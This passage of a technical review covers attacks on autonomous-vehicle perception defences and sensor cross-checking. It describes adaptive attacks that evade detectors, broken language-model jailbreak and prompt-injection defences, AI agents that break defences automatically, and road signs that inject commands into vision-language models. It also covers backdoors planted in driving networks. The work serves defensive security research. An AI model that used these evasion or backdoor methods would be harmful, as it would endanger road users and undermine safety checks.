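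Bouferroum and colleagues also tested the filter against attackers who know its whole design. Making the phantom about twice as bright lowered recall to 89.3% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation. Without its darkness tests, the filter kept a recall of 89.2% on the recordings however bright the phantom was. Speed is another limit, because the filter normally needs the phantom to appear in four scans. In simulation at 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one drive in five at two of the mirror angles. The filter also holds back suspicious points until it has classified them, so they reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, rather than 0.13 seconds for other points. A vehicle at 30 km/h travels about 6 metres in 0.73 seconds.

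The filter handles only single reflections from flat, stationary mirrors. It may also make mistakes around ordinary glass. Deleting the mirror images that shop fronts produce does no harm, but glass is partly transparent, so a person in dark clothes behind a bus shelter might meet the filter's conditions for a phantom and be deleted. The team has not yet run a dedicated test on glass façades or wet roads.

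## Attacks on the learned defence itself

The methods that fool a perception model also work on a learned detector. MirrorGuard's recall on real recordings fell by seven points when its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Other learned detectors have usually lost far more in such tests.

### One input for two models

Take a perception model f and a detector that raises an alarm when its score s exceeds the threshold τ. An attacker who knows about the detector needs a change δ that satisfies two conditions at once:

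f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) ≤ τ

Here x is the harmless input, y its correct answer, and δ any change that the attacker can physically make. PGD and similar methods can pursue both aims by maximising a single function,

J(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · s(x + δ)

in which J is the perception model's error and λ the weight on the detector's score. If the alarm still goes off, the attacker raises λ. If the perception model still gets the answer right, the attacker lowers it.

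How much a detector hinders one small step of this search depends on the angle φ between the direction in which the perception model's error rises fastest and the direction in which the detector's score rises fastest. The attacker can move at right angles to the detector's direction, which leaves the score practically unchanged while the error still rises sin φ times as much as it would without a detector. At 60 degrees, the error rises 87% as much. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values to adjust, and at each step the detector blocks only one direction among all their combinations.

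If changing an input in the direction that fools the perception model also moved it in the direction that triggers the detector, the detector would stop the attack altogether. A better detector comes closer to this. The two directions also change as the attacker searches, so the attacker may run out of inputs that both fool the model and evade the detector. On the road, a single printed pattern has to do both from changing distances and angles.

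### Why hidden gradients gave false comfort

Many defences passed their tests because the attack had no usable gradient to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the perception model. Raising a value from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both round to 96. The gradient is therefore zero, PGD makes no progress, and the defence gets an excellent score. But misleading images still exist, and the rounding even enlarges some small changes. Raising a value from 103 to 105, for example, moves the rounded value from 96 to 112.

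When a rounding step hides the gradient, attackers compute the gradient as if the step were absent and check each result against the real defence. If the defence adds random noise, they average the gradient over many random draws. If a detector outputs only "normal" or "attacked", they use the underlying score or train a copy of the detector. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) call hidden gradients the most common reason for false claims of robustness. They say defences that clean the input or reject suspicious inputs are among those that are easy to misjudge in this way.

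A many-step attack that does no more damage than a one-step attack is a warning sign. CARAMEL's denoiser scored 0.50 under FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.52 under PGD, which takes many. The cause may be simpler in this case. The project computed its attacks without the denoiser, so PGD's extra steps may only have fitted the change to the input more closely to the undefended model.

### The record since 2017

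In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. They evaded all ten by including the detector in the function that the attack optimises. A year later, Anish Athalye joined them to examine nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, whose modest gains have held since.

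Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. In some ways this was the most damaging result, because the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Designers may test mainly for the attacks they built a defence to resist, so a failed attack by an outsider is better evidence that the defence works than a failed attack by its designer.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models. These defences try to stop people from getting forbidden answers out of a model, or from hiding instructions in material that the model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against the two defences that rely on carefully worded prompts, a fixed collection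 of known attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while an adapted search succeeded in more than 95%.

Nasr and colleagues judge none of the 12 defences robust, including three that had used known attacks in training, much as adversarial training does for images. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences, and participants succeeded in every scenario.

Researchers choose which defences to attack and may prefer those that look weak, so these counts do not give a failure rate for all defences. But over eight years researchers have broken detectors, input cleaners and language model defences, often ones that had passed peer review. If a new learned detector has been tested only against older attacks, stopping them is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

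### Breaking defences automatically

Breaking a defence used to take a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can do it alone, starting from the code of published defences for image classifiers. In the paper's first version, general-purpose coding agents broke none of them. An agent that followed the steps a human expert would take broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 defences in the form their researchers had released. In the version published later that year, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

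The gap came partly from untidy research code, so it is weak evidence of how strong the remaining defences are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, broke 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, broke 30%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed the best published ones.

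Manufacturers can use the same agents to test a detector before installing it, and such tests might have caught many of the failures above. Attackers still have the advantage, because they need only one method that works, while the manufacturer has to find and block them all.

### From digital images to vehicles

Not all of these results apply to vehicles, because a roadside attacker controls only part of a scene and has only a few seconds. In most of the image tests, the attacker could set every pixel exactly, and someone attacking a chatbot can type anything and try again. The 90% success rates against language-model defences therefore do not predict how often a lidar or camera detector would fail.

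The need for adaptive tests does carry over. Nasr and colleagues also observe that simple automated methods have outperformed people at fooling image models, while skilled people still do better against language models. Camera and lidar detectors are more like image models, so attacking them may require computing time more than skill.

Few researchers have tested driving defences against adaptive attacks. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 53 papers, of which 48 presented attacks and 8 presented defences. Only three of the eight defence papers included any kind of adaptive attack.

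All three papers reported that their defences held. The paper that proposed CARLO and the redesigned lidar model tested them with attacks built around the physical rule that both depend on. Another applied existing adversarial attacks to its own defence model, which is a weaker test. The third attacked camera and lidar together. Most of the defences in these three papers check whether a detection is consistent with physics, context or another sensor. Shen and colleagues found no adaptive test of the two camera defences that used adversarial training or removed changes from the input.

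Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey of 121 papers still describes adaptive attacks as a significant challenge for defences that strengthen the model, so a higher count today would not necessarily mean better results. All three successes came from the designers' own tests, and tests of that kind proved too optimistic in 2020.

### Text on a sign

A model with more abilities can also have more weaknesses. For example, a vision-language model can read a poster with the word "Proceed" on it and may treat it as an instruction, while a perception model that recognises only standard road signs cannot read the word.

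In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed the signs that redirected DriveLM in 81.8% of tests. They searched for effective wording and appearance together. In one scene, a sign reading "Proceed" failed, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. They assume an attacker who cannot see inside the model but can test it beforehand and knows its task and general instructions.

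The team then tested the signs on images it had not used to design them. It also printed signs for a test in which another vehicle blocked a small robot vehicle's path, and ran the model on photographs from the robot's camera. The tests also included CloudTrack, a system that helps drones search for a particular car. The figures below show how often each model gave the output the attacker wanted.

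| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attacked | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |
| CloudTrack, new images | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, are very clear. Those for InternVL, a smaller open model, are weaker, particularly in the DriveLM test, where it often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o reading text better. If they are right, an improvement that makes a model more useful also exposes it to more attacks. Two models are too few to establish this, and newer models may be better at ignoring such signs.

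In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward. GPT-4o still output a command to proceed, on the grounds that the sign suggested doing so was safe.

CloudTrack is built like a learned defence. One network finds possible cars, and a vision-language model then checks which of them matches the description. The label "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car made this check accept the wrong vehicle. The vision-language detectors for false satellite positions, which compare a reported position with camera images, might have a similar weakness. A false street name in the camera's view could make a false position look correct, although CHAI did not test this.

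A manufacturer could have the software ignore all text that is not on a recognised road sign. That would remove much of this weakness, but also some of the reason for using a language model, which should help in rare cases such as a handwritten "Road flooded" sign.

### A backdoor in one network among many

A backdoor lets an attacker plant a failure in a model during training. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) trained one into a driving model by adding altered examples to its data. When a red balloon appeared, the model output a command to accelerate suddenly 92% of the time, compared with only 0.3% when there was no balloon. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal such a fault. An attacker could plant the same kind of backdoor in a detector, so that it outputs "normal" whenever a particular object is in view.

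*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) hides a backdoor more deeply, in a SuperNet. This is a single network that contains up to about 10¹⁹ smaller ones, which share parameters. The software can switch between these subnetworks while driving. For instance, a slow-moving car in a storm could use a large, accurate subnetwork, and a car on a clear motorway could use a smaller, faster one. The attack puts a backdoor into one chosen subnetwork and leaves most of the others almost unaffected.

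The shared parameters make it difficult to confine a backdoor to one subnetwork. The team trained a SuperNet on German traffic signs, then continued training it with a black square on 10% of the images. The backdoor spread to practically every subnetwork, so testing almost any of them would have exposed it. Restricting the extra training to one subnetwork helped only a little. VillainNet therefore adds a penalty based on how much each subnetwork differs from the chosen one in size, structure or shared parameters. The backdoor then worked about 99% of the time in the chosen subnetwork, and the trigger had hardly any effect in most others.

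A tester had to sample 66 subnetworks on average before finding an affected one, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If the tester picks subnetworks at random, an average of 66 means that about one in 66 is affected. Testing 66 would then find one only 63% of the time, and a 95% chance would require testing about 200. This is expensive but feasible for a large manufacturer that already suspects this kind of attack and has a test that recognises the backdoor in an affected subnetwork.

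Oygenblik and colleagues tested their attack on two datasets of small images, not on a vehicle. The attacker needs access through the supply chain, an accomplice at the manufacturer, or malware on the training computers, and must also know how the vehicle chooses its subnetworks. An attack with a printed sign requires far less. But training a SuperNet can take over a thousand GPU hours, so companies share trained ones, and an attacker could use that sharing to gain access.

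This bears on premise 4, the claim that AI belongs in the sensor. Sensors have little computing power, so a network that can shrink to fit what is available would suit them well. But a manufacturer that bought such a network ready-made and installed it in every sensor would also install any backdoor it contained.

### Detectors that fail together

Several detectors should protect a vehicle better than one. Suppose that three detectors each catch 90% of attacks and that their misses are independent. All three then miss 0.1³, or 0.1%, of attacks. If an adaptive attack cuts each detector's detection rate to 30%, all three miss 0.7³, or 34.3%, which is 343 times as many.

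Independence is a generous assumption. Let m be each detector's miss rate and c the correlation between the misses of any two detectors. In a simple model, all three share the same result in a proportion c of cases and produce independent results in the rest. The share of attacks that all of them miss is then

c · m + (1 − c) · m³

| Correlation c | All three miss, if each catches 90% | All three miss, if each catches 30% |
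|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 52% |
| 1 | 10% | 70% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of having three detectors. At a correlation of 0.5, about 50 times as many ordinary attacks get through as would if the detectors were independent.

Shared training data raises this correlation. If developers train three detectors on the same recordings of normal driving, all three will have little data on the same rare situations. If the detectors are built on the same pretrained network, an input that misleads that network can mislead all of them. The correlation is strongest when every camera uses a copy of the same detector, because a sign that evades one copy will probably evade the others that have it in view.

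The closest evidence comes from perception models. The phantom car computed for Apollo's model did not fool the other designs tested, but the phantom car that imitated a half-hidden car fooled all three designs. Using different designs therefore helps only if they do not share a weakness.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that images altered to fool public models also fooled commercial ones. They attribute this to low-level features that models of different designs share.

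A manufacturer can measure the correlation by running all three detectors on the same adaptive attacks. Separate test reports for each detector would not show how many attacks all three miss. If each detector misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks and all three miss the same 50, c is about 0.5.

### What a roadside attacker lacks

Proponents of learned detection reply that real attackers are far more limited than researchers because they cannot see the model's parameters, query the detector thousands of times, or place a laser pulse or a pattern as precisely as a computer can change a pixel.

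Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that attackers rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors, software or current state, and that weather, lighting and obstructions interfere with whatever they project or print. Yet of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% assumed complete knowledge of the system, 24.1% partial knowledge and only 9.3% none. One published attack on satellite positioning requires the victim's own lidar data. Attacks that do not need inside knowledge are usually weaker. Many attacks also have to be sustained, and producing a false prediction over six successive frames proved much harder than in one.

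The claim that attackers lack access is the weakest part of the reply. Anyone can buy a production car, take it apart and test signs on it in private for months, although this is harder with a robotaxi that is not for sale. An attacker can also develop the attack on a public model, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues did, and test several versions before using the best. Their images, however, required exact control over every pixel.

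*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that nearly all the driving attacks it reviewed needed no prior knowledge of the vehicle's system. Shen and colleagues' figures appear to contradict this because their count includes knowledge of the targeted AI model, which an attacker may need even without the vehicle's source code. Attacks on models that combine several sensors almost always needed complete knowledge of the model.

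The point about precision is stronger, but it depends on the attack. A laser has to hit a small sensor on a moving car, and having to get past a detector as well leaves even less room for error. A printed sign stays where the attacker puts it, and in the robot test such signs worked on GPT-4o about nine times in ten, in varied lighting and positions. The need for precision therefore gives a learned detector some protection against transmitted signals, but much less against roadside objects and signs.

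### Raising the cost

Another reply is that stopping all the easy attacks would be well worthwhile, even if an expert could break the defence. If an attack takes a specialist several weeks, most people with a grudge against robotaxis will do something else, perhaps stealing a stop sign, which no model can prevent.

Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, but only if the amount is prohibitive, as it is for breaking good encryption. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure. This standard may be too strict for vehicles, since attackers on the road also risk being caught, but it fits attackers who can do all the difficult work at home.

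The important distinction is between the cost of designing an attack and the cost of each use. If designing an attack costs D, each use costs u, and the attacker uses it n times, the average cost per use is

D / n + u

Suppose a learned detector raises the design cost D from €1,000 to €50,000. That is a strong deterrent to a single attack, but if the attacker or others who copy the design put up 500 signs, the detector adds only €98 to the cost of each sign. A large fleet with identical software makes such copying worthwhile, and AI agents that break defences may lower D again.

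A defence that raises u remains useful however many people copy the attack. Attackers who need expensive laser equipment, for example, can use it in only one place at a time and risk discovery with each use. Hardware defences such as coded pulses can raise both costs. A learned detector may also raise u, for instance if only a large, conspicuous sign can get past it, but this has to be confirmed by testing.

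### Replacing the model

The last reply, premise 5, is that manufacturers can replace a broken model. An attack fitted to one detector may fail against its successor, so frequent updates could keep attackers from recovering their design costs. A manufacturer can also add a newly discovered attack to the training data for every vehicle in the fleet within days or weeks, while a driver who has learned to distrust a sign cannot pass that knowledge on to anyone else's car.

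However, the manufacturer first has to notice the attack. An attack that gets past the detector raises no alarm, and the vehicle's records may show only unexplained braking. The new model then needs its own test for false alarms, because the old results do not cover it. Manufacturers can reuse recorded drives for this test, so it need not take long, but the attack works until vehicles receive the update.

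Retraining may also leave some weaknesses in place. The defences trained on known language-model attacks still failed against adapted ones, and a new detector trained mostly on the old data will probably keep some of the old gaps. The attacker can then adapt the previous attack. A certified defence would end this cycle of attack and retraining, but only for input changes within its stated limit.

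Frequent replacement works best if the new model differs in more than its parameters, for example in its training data or the measurements it uses. But each replacement also gives anyone with access to the training process another chance to insert a backdoor. A digital signature on the update only proves who sent it, so a backdoored model signed by its manufacturer would pass that check.

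## Checking the sensors against one another

The main alternative to putting AI in every sensor is to check that different sensors agree with each other and with the laws of motion. An attacker then has to deceive several sensors at once, with false readings that pass both checks. A mathematical result also shows how many sensors can give false readings before this method fails, a limit that testing a learned detector cannot establish.

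### How many sensors can be wrong

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead as 40.1, 39.8 and 12.0 metres, and each is normally accurate to within half a metre. No single distance fits all three readings, so at least one is false. If the attacker controls only one sensor, it must be the third, and the car is about 40 metres away, because discarding either of the other readings would leave two that are about 28 metres apart.

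If the attacker may control two sensors, the same readings could also mean that the car is 12 metres away and both of the other readings are false. With only two sensors, reading 39.8 and 12.0 metres, the vehicle can detect the conflict but can't tell which reading is false. Always acting on the shorter distance would avoid a collision, but it would also let a single false echo stop the vehicle.

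Secure state estimation, a branch of control theory, generalises this example. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, describe a system with p sensors by two equations:

x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + a(t)

Here x is the true state, such as position and speed, u the control commands, y the sensor readings and a whatever the attacker adds to those readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands change it and what each sensor measures. The attacker may add any values, but only to a fixed group of at most s sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the true state can always be recovered if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2s sensors were removed.

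The number is 2s because the attacker can create a tie. Suppose two states would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors. The attacker falsifies half of those 2s sensors to match the wrong state, while the other half still match the true one. The readings now fit either state with s false sensors, so no algorithm, learned or fixed, can tell which state is true. If each sensor could determine the state on its own, recovery would therefore require fewer than half of them to be corrupted. The vehicle could then recover the state with one false sensor out of three, but not with one out of two. Detecting a conflict takes only one uncorrupted sensor.

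This proof assumes a linear system and noise-free sensors. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) extends the problem to noisy sensors. When sensors are noisy, a reading that is false by less than the normal error can't be told apart from a genuine one. In the example above, this lets an attacker falsify a reading by about half a metre.

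A bigger difficulty is that few sensors on a vehicle are equivalent. GPS and lidar can both locate a vehicle on a map, but inertial sensors measure only how it moves. Inertial sensors cannot determine the vehicle's position without GPS and lidar, so these three sensors fail the condition even for a single attack. In practice, the vehicle can calculate its path for a while from its approximate position when the attack began. But a constant error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration grows into a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

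### Agreement with the laws of motion

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its GPS position jumps by 10 metres in that time, something is wrong. In *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Akowuah and Kong (2021) call this kind of relation between speed and position a physical invariant, a property that a physical system always has because it obeys the laws of nature.

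Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, built a check of this kind for cars and drones. Known equations describe how steering and acceleration change a car's position, direction and speed. Engineers fit the unknown constants to recorded journeys, such as a drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors. While the vehicle is moving, the software predicts each sensor's next reading and calculates the difference r between the prediction and the actual reading. It then updates a running total,

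S(k + 1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b stops ordinary errors from accumulating. With b = 0.1 metres and τ = 1 metre, for example, a constant difference of 0.5 metres adds 0.4 to the total each time and triggers an alarm at the third reading.

In one test, a model car used a camera to follow a line, and false images shifted the apparent distance to the line by half a metre. The check raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds, and it detected false GPS positions on a drone after 0.2 seconds. But the researchers inserted the false data with software, so they did not have to produce a convincing false signal physically. The check also needs at least one sensor or control signal that the attacker has not falsified, and Quinonez and colleagues exclude attacks that falsify all of them.

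An attacker who knows b and τ can keep the total from exceeding the threshold. In the example, the first false reading could differ from the prediction by 1.1 metres and every later one by 0.1 metres, and the total would never exceed 1. Because the software also uses the false readings to make its next prediction, small errors can build up. Quinonez and colleagues report that an attacker could crash a drone without being detected by an earlier check that used simpler, linear equations. They found their own method more resilient, partly because its more accurate predictions allow a lower threshold.

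### Fusion can hide a disagreement

Most autonomous vehicles already combine data from several sensors, but fusing the data into a single estimate can hide the disagreement between sensors that would have revealed an attack.

A common method weights each reading by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the typical error is 0.1 metres for lidar and 0.5 metres for GPS, GPS gets about 4% of the weight, and a GPS position that is 1 metre off moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the lidar error might rise to 1 metre. GPS would then get 80% of the weight, and the same false position would move the estimate by 80 centimetres.

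*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPS spoofing could defeat sensor fusion in a production-grade localisation system, although engineers had generally believed that fusion could stop such attacks in practice. With at most half a day of preparation, the paper's method found attack settings that succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

Learned fusion models have a similar weakness, and their weights are harder to inspect. Suppose a model gives the camera 70% of the weight and lidar 30% when it decides whether a car is present. Both sensors normally give the car a score of 0.9. If a patch lowers the camera's score to 0.1, the combined score falls to 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the model misses the car even though lidar still detects it clearly. Comparing the two scores separately would expose the conflict. Real fusion models combine features in much more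 complicated ways, but an attack on one sensor can mislead them for the same reason.

An attacker may be able to mislead a fusion model by delaying one sensor's data, without falsifying any recordings. If the model combines a current camera image with a lidar scan from half a second earlier, an object approaching at 20 metres per second appears in two places 10 metres apart. The model may then miss the object or misplace it. The usual protocol for synchronising clocks on a vehicle's Ethernet network has no cryptographic authentication, so an attacker with access to that network could cause such delays.

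*D-SLAMSpoof* allows a comparison between fusing inertial data with lidar data and checking the two against each other. Nagata and colleagues attacked three localisation programs that work out a vehicle's movement by matching successive lidar scans. Two of the programs also fuse inertial data. Earlier attacks injected a simple curved wall, and the errors it caused partly cancelled out. The new attack injects shapes that push the estimate in one direction, and moves them slightly between scans, but not far enough for the software to reject them as outliers.

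In simulations with the attacker at 100 places along each of three recorded routes, the older attack shifted the estimated position by at least 3 metres in 22.8% of trials on average, and the new attack did so in 87.2%. In a real indoor test with an older type of lidar, the new attack succeeded nearly every time against all three programs, so fusing inertial data did not prevent it.

The researchers then used inertial data as a separate check. Their software calculates

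D = w₁ · (error in direction) + w₂ · (error in speed)

where the errors are the differences between the lidar estimate and the inertial one. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the lidar estimate and continues on inertial data until the attack ends. In simulation, this check caught 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were real. The share of real alarms would be much lower on ordinary roads, where attacks are rare.

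They did not test an attacker who knows about the check and moves the estimate slowly. The attacker may not need to move it far, since Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to make a vehicle leave its lane on an ordinary road. At 20 metres per second, a 1% error in measured speed is 0.2 metres per second. A false drift at that rate would look like an ordinary measurement error and reach 0.29 metres in about one and a half seconds. It is unclear whether a roadside laser could control the drift that finely.

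### Learned comparisons

Some relationships are too complicated to describe with a few equations. A pedestrian moves differently from a car, for example, but no law of physics defines the difference exactly. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a neural network trained to recognise objects by their movement alone. The network receives only the position, height and width of the box around an object in successive camera images. If it classifies the object as a car but the perception model has labelled it a person, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

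PercepGuard detected up to 99% of adversarial patch attacks on real driving recordings, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Against adaptive attacks that also changed the shape of the boxes, its detection rate fell to 85.6%. When the researchers added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed, which other sensors can measure, and retrained the network, the detection rate against adaptive attacks rose to 99% in simulation. In real driving tests with patches on a screen or from a projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

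These are among the best results for any learned defence in this field, although they come from the designers' own tests. PercepGuard detects only misclassified objects. It cannot detect an attack that makes an object vanish, because that leaves no movement to classify. The false alarm rate is also high for everyday driving. At a rate of 5%, a vehicle that tracked 1,000 road users in an hour would raise 50 false alarms.

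Several related defences followed in 2024. To detect spoofing, *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks in real time whether sensor data are consistent in space and time. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested its consistency checks on recorded data and in real driving, and reports that they also resist adaptive attacks. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) found that adaptive attacks on its defence needed changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

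Cross-checking is therefore not always an alternative to AI:

| Check | What it compares | What developers fit to data | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIOR | Sensor readings and equations of motion | A few physical constants and the thresholds | Camera attack detected after 0.1 s |
| Inertial check in *D-SLAMSpoof* | Lidar position and inertial path | Two weights and a threshold | 97% of attacks in simulation |
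| PercepGuard with speed data | An object's label and its movement | A neural network | 99% of adaptive attacks in simulation |

The results come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the three checks. Akowuah and Kong distinguish "grey-box" methods such as SAVIOR, which fit constants in known equations, from "black-box" methods, which learn the whole relationship from data. Quinonez and colleagues prefer known equations because a neural network may learn movements that a real drone cannot make, and because its alarms do not show what went wrong. Even a fixed comparison usually needs neural networks first, to turn a camera image into a statement such as "car, 40 metres ahead" that software can compare with the lidar data.

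The choice between sensor-level AI and cross-checking is partly a choice between using data from one sensor and using data from many. Someone who thinks AI should be the main defence could put the learned model in the central computer, which receives all the data. They would have to give up most of premise 4, which places the model in the sensor, but could keep the other premises. PercepGuard's results support this position, since adding two speed measurements cut the share of adaptive attacks it missed from 14.4% to about 1%.

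### When one attack deceives several sensors

Cross-checking works only if the sensors really measure the same thing. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) reports on an attack by Spencer Hallyburton, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues that exploits a gap between camera and lidar. A single camera measures an object's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. It can estimate the distance as

Z = f · W / w

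where f is the focal length in pixels, W the object's real width and w its width in the image. With f = 1,000, a car that is 90 pixels wide could be 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away, or 2 metres wide and about 22 metres away.

Hallyburton and colleagues added a few false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, within the part of the camera's view that the car already occupied. The camera confirmed a car in that direction, and the system misjudged the car's distance by several metres. Moving the points also changes the car's apparent speed. If the false distance shrinks by an extra half metre every tenth of a second, the car ahead appears to cruise control software to have slowed by 18 km/h. This is expected under the condition for secure state estimation, because the camera provides little information about distance and lidar is almost the only sensor measuring it.

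A stereo camera or a radar would provide a real second measurement. Hallyburton favours stereo cameras but says nobody has sufficiently validated the software for deciding whether they agree with lidar, or what to do if they do not. A vehicle would also need several pairs of cameras to see all around it. Pajic thinks few people would bother to set up such a laser attack on a motorway and considers it a greater danger to military vehicles.

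An attacker can also make the sensors agree on something false by placing a single object in the lane or at the roadside. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape misled the camera and lidar perception models at the same time, so that fusion software failed to detect them. They 3D-printed such objects and reported success rates above 90%.

The number of independent sensors matters more than the total number. Suppose a vehicle uses three cameras, a lidar and a radar to check for an obstacle, and the majority decides. It can then tolerate wrong readings from any two sensors. But if all three cameras use the same perception model, one adversarial patch may fool them all, and they would outvote the lidar and the radar by three to two. If the vehicle had only one camera, the lidar and the radar would outvote it, so the two extra cameras make the vehicle more vulnerable to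 this attack.

A better rule gives one vote to each group of sensors that a single attack could deceive together. With one vote each for cameras, lidar and radar, the vehicle withstands the patch. But the groups depend on the attack. An object like those of Cao and colleagues deceives camera and lidar together, so they share a vote, which leaves only two votes and no majority when they differ. Developers have to choose the groups in advance, and their choice may be wrong for an unfamiliar attack. Anomaly detectors were also supposed to solve this problem of unfamiliar attacks.

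Pajic suggests that nearby cars could share data, because a physical attack is unlikely to affect many cars at once and different makes may run different software. CARAMEL's cooperative position check used a similar principle. Each car then has to decide whether to trust messages from unknown cars, which is a task for cryptography more than for AI.

### How much a second sensor helps

Supporters of fusion reply that these attacks are harder to carry out than attacks on one sensor, and that fusion still stops many simpler ones. According to Duke University, combining cameras and lidar had proved very robust against earlier attacks, and systems could recognise false lidar points that were far from anything in the camera image.

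The best way to measure the benefit of a second sensor is to run the same attack with and without it. CARAMEL's camera tests came close to this, and adding lidar raised the score under the strongest BIM attack from 0.03 to 0.81. PercepGuard's speed data gave a smaller but still large benefit against adaptive attacks. In both cases, the benefit came from information that the attack had not falsified.

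A second sensor can also make detection easier. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) tested a fixed check that searches lidar data for the shadows that hidden objects should cast. It raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 harmless scenes (about 61%) because naturally sparse areas looked like shadows. A camera image showing a car in such an area would be much clearer evidence that the lidar had missed something.

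Checking sensors against one another helps least with road signs and traffic lights, because lidar and radar can detect a sign but only a camera can read its text or see the colour of a light. Man and colleagues describe earlier work that checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape fit together, since a stop sign must be octagonal. This makes it harder to fool the system with a sticker, but all three clues come from the same camera image. A map can provide an independent check on permanent signs, but not on temporary signs at roadworks or the current colour of a traffic light. For these, the vehicle still depends largely on how well its camera models withstand an attack.

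## How far sensor attacks succeed on whole vehicles

A sticker that makes a camera's perception model miss a pedestrian does not necessarily cause a crash. Another sensor may detect the pedestrian, the tracker may still hold their position from a moment earlier, or the vehicle may already be slowing for a red light. Many experiments on sensor attacks leave these factors out, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would cause a crash.

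### How an error reaches the brakes

For their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph of each published attack. Each graph starts with a physical action, such as firing a laser at a lidar, and traces the resulting error through the driving software to an outcome such as hard braking. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to continue. The researchers also graded every error on properties such as precision (how closely the attacker controls it), continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and distance from the vehicle.

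Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists later checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The grades are expert judgements, so a graph can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often it will fail.

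The phantom car can make the vehicle brake by appearing directly ahead or by moving towards the vehicle's path at a distance. Creating a phantom less than 5 metres ahead remains difficult against modern lidars and robust perception models.

A moving phantom can trigger braking from much further away. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the phantom is 30 metres ahead and 12 metres to the left, moving towards the lane at 4 metres per second. Both would reach the same spot in three seconds, so the planner may brake immediately, although every false point is more than 30 metres away. To maintain the illusion, the attacker has to move the phantom 40 centimetres every tenth of a second. The tracker makes this easier by filling in an occasional missing frame.

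An attack that uses false lidar data works only if those data outweigh the camera data when the vehicle fuses them. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in one survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Many published success rates are therefore probably too high for vehicles with several kinds of sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), for example, found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on such vehicles.

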